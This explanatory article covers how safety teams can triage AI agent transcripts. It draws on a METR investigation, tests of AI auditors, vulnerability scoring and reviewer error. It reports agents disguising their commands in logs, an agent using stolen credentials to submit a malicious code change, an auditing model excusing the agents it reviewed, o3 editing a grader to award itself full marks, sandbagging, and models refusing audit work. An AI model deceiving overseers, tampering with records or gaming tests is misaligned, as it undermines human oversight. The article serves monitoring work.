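Some agents had also altered the evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had disguised at least one of its actions by making it look as if it had run a different command. The cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. But a priority score can't be more reliable than the record it's based on, so a safety team should store its logs where agents can't edit them, and treat any sign of tampering as a reason to move a transcript up the queue.

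### When AI does the reading

Three people couldn't read all the transcripts, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They used about $400,000 of model credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. At that price, analysing 10 million ordinary sessions would cost $3 billion. Even if prices fell a hundredfold, a company would have to reserve this kind of analysis for the few cases that cheaper checks had already flagged.

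METR calls the analysis agents "often-unreliable". One missed a large amount of data when it made an early chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two data sets. The agents also produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis, often without highlighting the most important findings, so the investigators had to triage that analysis too.

More worryingly, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with an innocent-sounding description. The first analysis agent didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board", meaning the other agents on the message board. Semafor compares this to excusing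 a bank robber because his fellow robbers approved the job. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, semi-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation".

Sympathy of this kind does more damage to a queue than random error. If a judge rates a deceptive action one tier too low whenever the agent offers an excuse, the tenfold weights cut that action's score to a tenth of what it should be, while honest mistakes keep their full score. The failures that most need human review would then move down the queue. One possible remedy is to have the judge list the agent's actions and rate the session before seeing the agent's reasoning, then rate it again with the reasoning included. A large difference between the two ratings would be a reason for a person to review the session.

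The analysts also had a possible conflict of interest, since copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident. METR didn't catch the model lying in its analysis, but wasn't confident it would have noticed. A team in this position could send a sample of transcripts to a model from another developer and have people read the cases where the two models disagree.

METR still thinks the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI, but that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors. For a safety team, this suggests having AI find passages and having people decide what those passages mean, at least near the front of the queue.

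### How much AI auditors catch

METR's doubts prompted Hall and Thompson (2026) to run a small test, reported in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* in the newsletter Free Systems. They tested AI auditors, including GPT-6 Astra, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on agent transcripts in which people had labelled misbehaviour for METR in 2025. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best of them caught nearly all the reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on its task, and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which it hides what it can do.

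Some of the cheating was blatant. OpenAI's o3 model, asked to solve a programming problem, found that it shared some code with the grading program. It edited that code to give itself full marks and explained the trick in its written reasoning. All the auditors caught it. The sandbagging cases were less natural, because researchers typically made them by telling a model to sabotage a task and then deleting those instructions from its reasoning. Agents that sabotage work without being told to may leave different traces, so the 80% may not apply to them.

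The next table applies an 80% catch rate and a 5% false-positive rate to 100,000 sessions, assuming a person needs 10 minutes to check an alert and works 40 hours a week.

| Share of sessions with a failure | Failures caught | False alarms | Alerts read per failure caught | Weeks of work for one person |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 1,600 | 4,900 | 4 | 27 |
| 0.1% | 80 | 4,995 | 63 | 21 |
| 0.01% | 8 | 5,000 | 626 | 21 |

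The top row uses the rate that Zhang found for each type of severe misbehaviour. As failures become rarer, the review work hardly shrinks, because false alarms account for nearly all of it. Ten minutes is also optimistic for reviewing a long agent log.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they could test aren't a feasible way to catch nearly every case of misbehaviour, but are extremely useful for estimating how common it is. The first conclusion applies to an auditor that either flags a transcript or doesn't. If an auditor's scores also separate strong suspicions from weak ones, a team with time for 50 transcripts can read the 50 highest-scoring ones and ignore the other 5,000 alerts. Whether that works depends on how well the scores rank the alerts, which a catch rate at one threshold doesn't measure.

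The second conclusion holds only for fairly common behaviour. Suppose a team corrects its count by assuming that 5% of harmless sessions are flagged, when the true figure is 5.1%. If 2% of sessions contain a failure, the team will estimate 2.1%, which is close enough. If only 0.01% contain one, it will estimate 0.14%, which is 14 times the true rate.

Two newer models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to assess the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that the models would have complied with a different prompt, but kept the original wording to compare their results with METR's. In a live queue, a refusal leaves a transcript without a score, and software that treats a missing score as zero would put that transcript at the back. If dangerous content makes refusals more likely, the team could miss some of the transcripts it most needs to review. It would be safer to send refused transcripts to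 another model, and to a person if that model also refuses.

### Lessons from software vulnerabilities

Computer security teams have more experience with this kind of queue, because researchers report far more software flaws than most organisations can fix. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that somebody will try to exploit it in the next 30 days. FIRST, an association of incident response teams, maintains both.

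FIRST judges a rule for choosing flaws by its effort, coverage and efficiency. Effort is the share of all flaws that a team following the rule would fix. Coverage, or recall, is the share of exploited flaws that the team would fix. Efficiency, or precision, is the share of the team's fixes that would go to exploited flaws. In a comparison dated October 2023, FIRST applied two rules to 139,473 published flaws, of which attackers exploited 3,852 in the following 30 days.

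| Rule | Flaws to fix | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 80,024 | 57.4% | 82.2% | 4.0% |
| EPSS probability of 10% or more | 3,735 | 2.7% | 63.2% | 65.2% |

The CVSS rule catches 731 more exploited flaws but requires 76,289 more fixes, or about 104 for each additional exploited flaw caught. Since 2.8% of all the flaws were exploited, a flaw selected by CVSS was only 1.4 times as likely to be exploited as one selected at random, while a flaw selected by EPSS was about 24 times as likely. FIRST released a newer version of EPSS in March 2025, so the exact figures are out of date, but the comparison shows why coverage should be reported together with workload.

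The comparison is also a little unfair to CVSS, which measures how bad an attack would be, not how likely it is. EPSS estimates likelihood but ignores severity. A flaw that exposes a list of printer names can have the same EPSS score as one that gives an attacker control of a hospital's network, and coverage counts them equally. A safety team that copied this method would need to weight failures by harm.

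Security researchers can check what each ranking rule missed because sensors on many networks record attempted attacks, whether or not anyone had ranked the targeted flaw highly. This record is incomplete, but it is independent of the rules. Safety teams mostly lack such a record, and their own collections of recorded cases will be much smaller.

### Reviewers miss rare things

Ranking a severe failure in the first k places is no use if the reviewer doesn't recognise it. People doing visual searches miss things more often when they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005 that volunteers looking for objects in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe reported a similar result with experts in 2013. Radiologists missed 30% of known breast cancers that the researchers had slipped into the normal work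 of a screening clinic, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where half the cases were positive.

The effect may be smaller for transcripts, which take longer to read than a picture takes to search. Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that volunteers avoided most of the extra misses when they could correct their last answer, which suggests that many of the errors were hasty responses. A reviewer who can reread a conversation before deciding has a similar chance to correct a mistake. But after seeing 400 harmless transcripts in a row, a reviewer still has good reason to expect that the next will be harmless.

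A good ranking gives reviewers more reason to stay alert because more of the transcripts they read contain severe failures. In the invented set, Ranking B raises the share of severe failures from 0.4% overall to 8% in the 50 transcripts people read. Staying alert is harder in random audits of the unread items, where severe failures are rarest. If auditors miss 30% of the severe failures in their sample, an estimate of 100 severe failures among the unread items should be about 143.

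Teams can plant known failures in the queue to measure how many a reviewer misses. This also makes failures less rare, which may improve reviewers' attention. For the most important transcripts, a second reader who hasn't seen the first reader's verdict is a better safeguard, but this takes a lot of reviewer time.

### Drifting scores and growing piles

Scores can change without any change in the harm they are meant to measure. A new version of the monitor may rate the same behaviour one tier higher, which multiplies its estimated harm by ten. A new model under review may write its reasoning differently and set off more or fewer alarms.

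To tell these causes apart, a team can keep a fixed set of labelled transcripts and score it again after every update. If the scores on the fixed set change, the monitor has changed. If they stay the same while scores on live traffic rise, the traffic has changed, and the team needs to read some of it to check whether the new alarms are real. The set should include severe failures and harmless cases that are easy to mistake for failures, and the team will have to add to it as agents start doing new kinds of work.

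Growth in traffic is easier to predict. Suppose reviewers can read 50 alerts a week and the monitor sends them 55. After a year, 260 alerts are waiting. If the team reads them in order of arrival, a new severe failure waits more than five weeks. If it reads the highest scores first, severe failures with high scores are still read promptly, but the lowest-scoring alerts are never read.

The score of the last transcript that reviewers reach each week is more informative than the size of the backlog, because most of the unread alerts may be harmless. If that score rises from 2 units of expected harm to 10, and the fixed set shows that the monitor hasn't changed, the team is leaving transcripts unread that it would have reviewed a few months earlier. That is a stronger argument for hiring another reviewer than a large backlog is. Raising the alert threshold would remove the backlog from the team's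 reports without reducing the harm in it.

Legal deadlines can also override the queue's order. California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A case that might meet such a definition has to go to someone who can decide that day whether it does, even if another case has a higher score.
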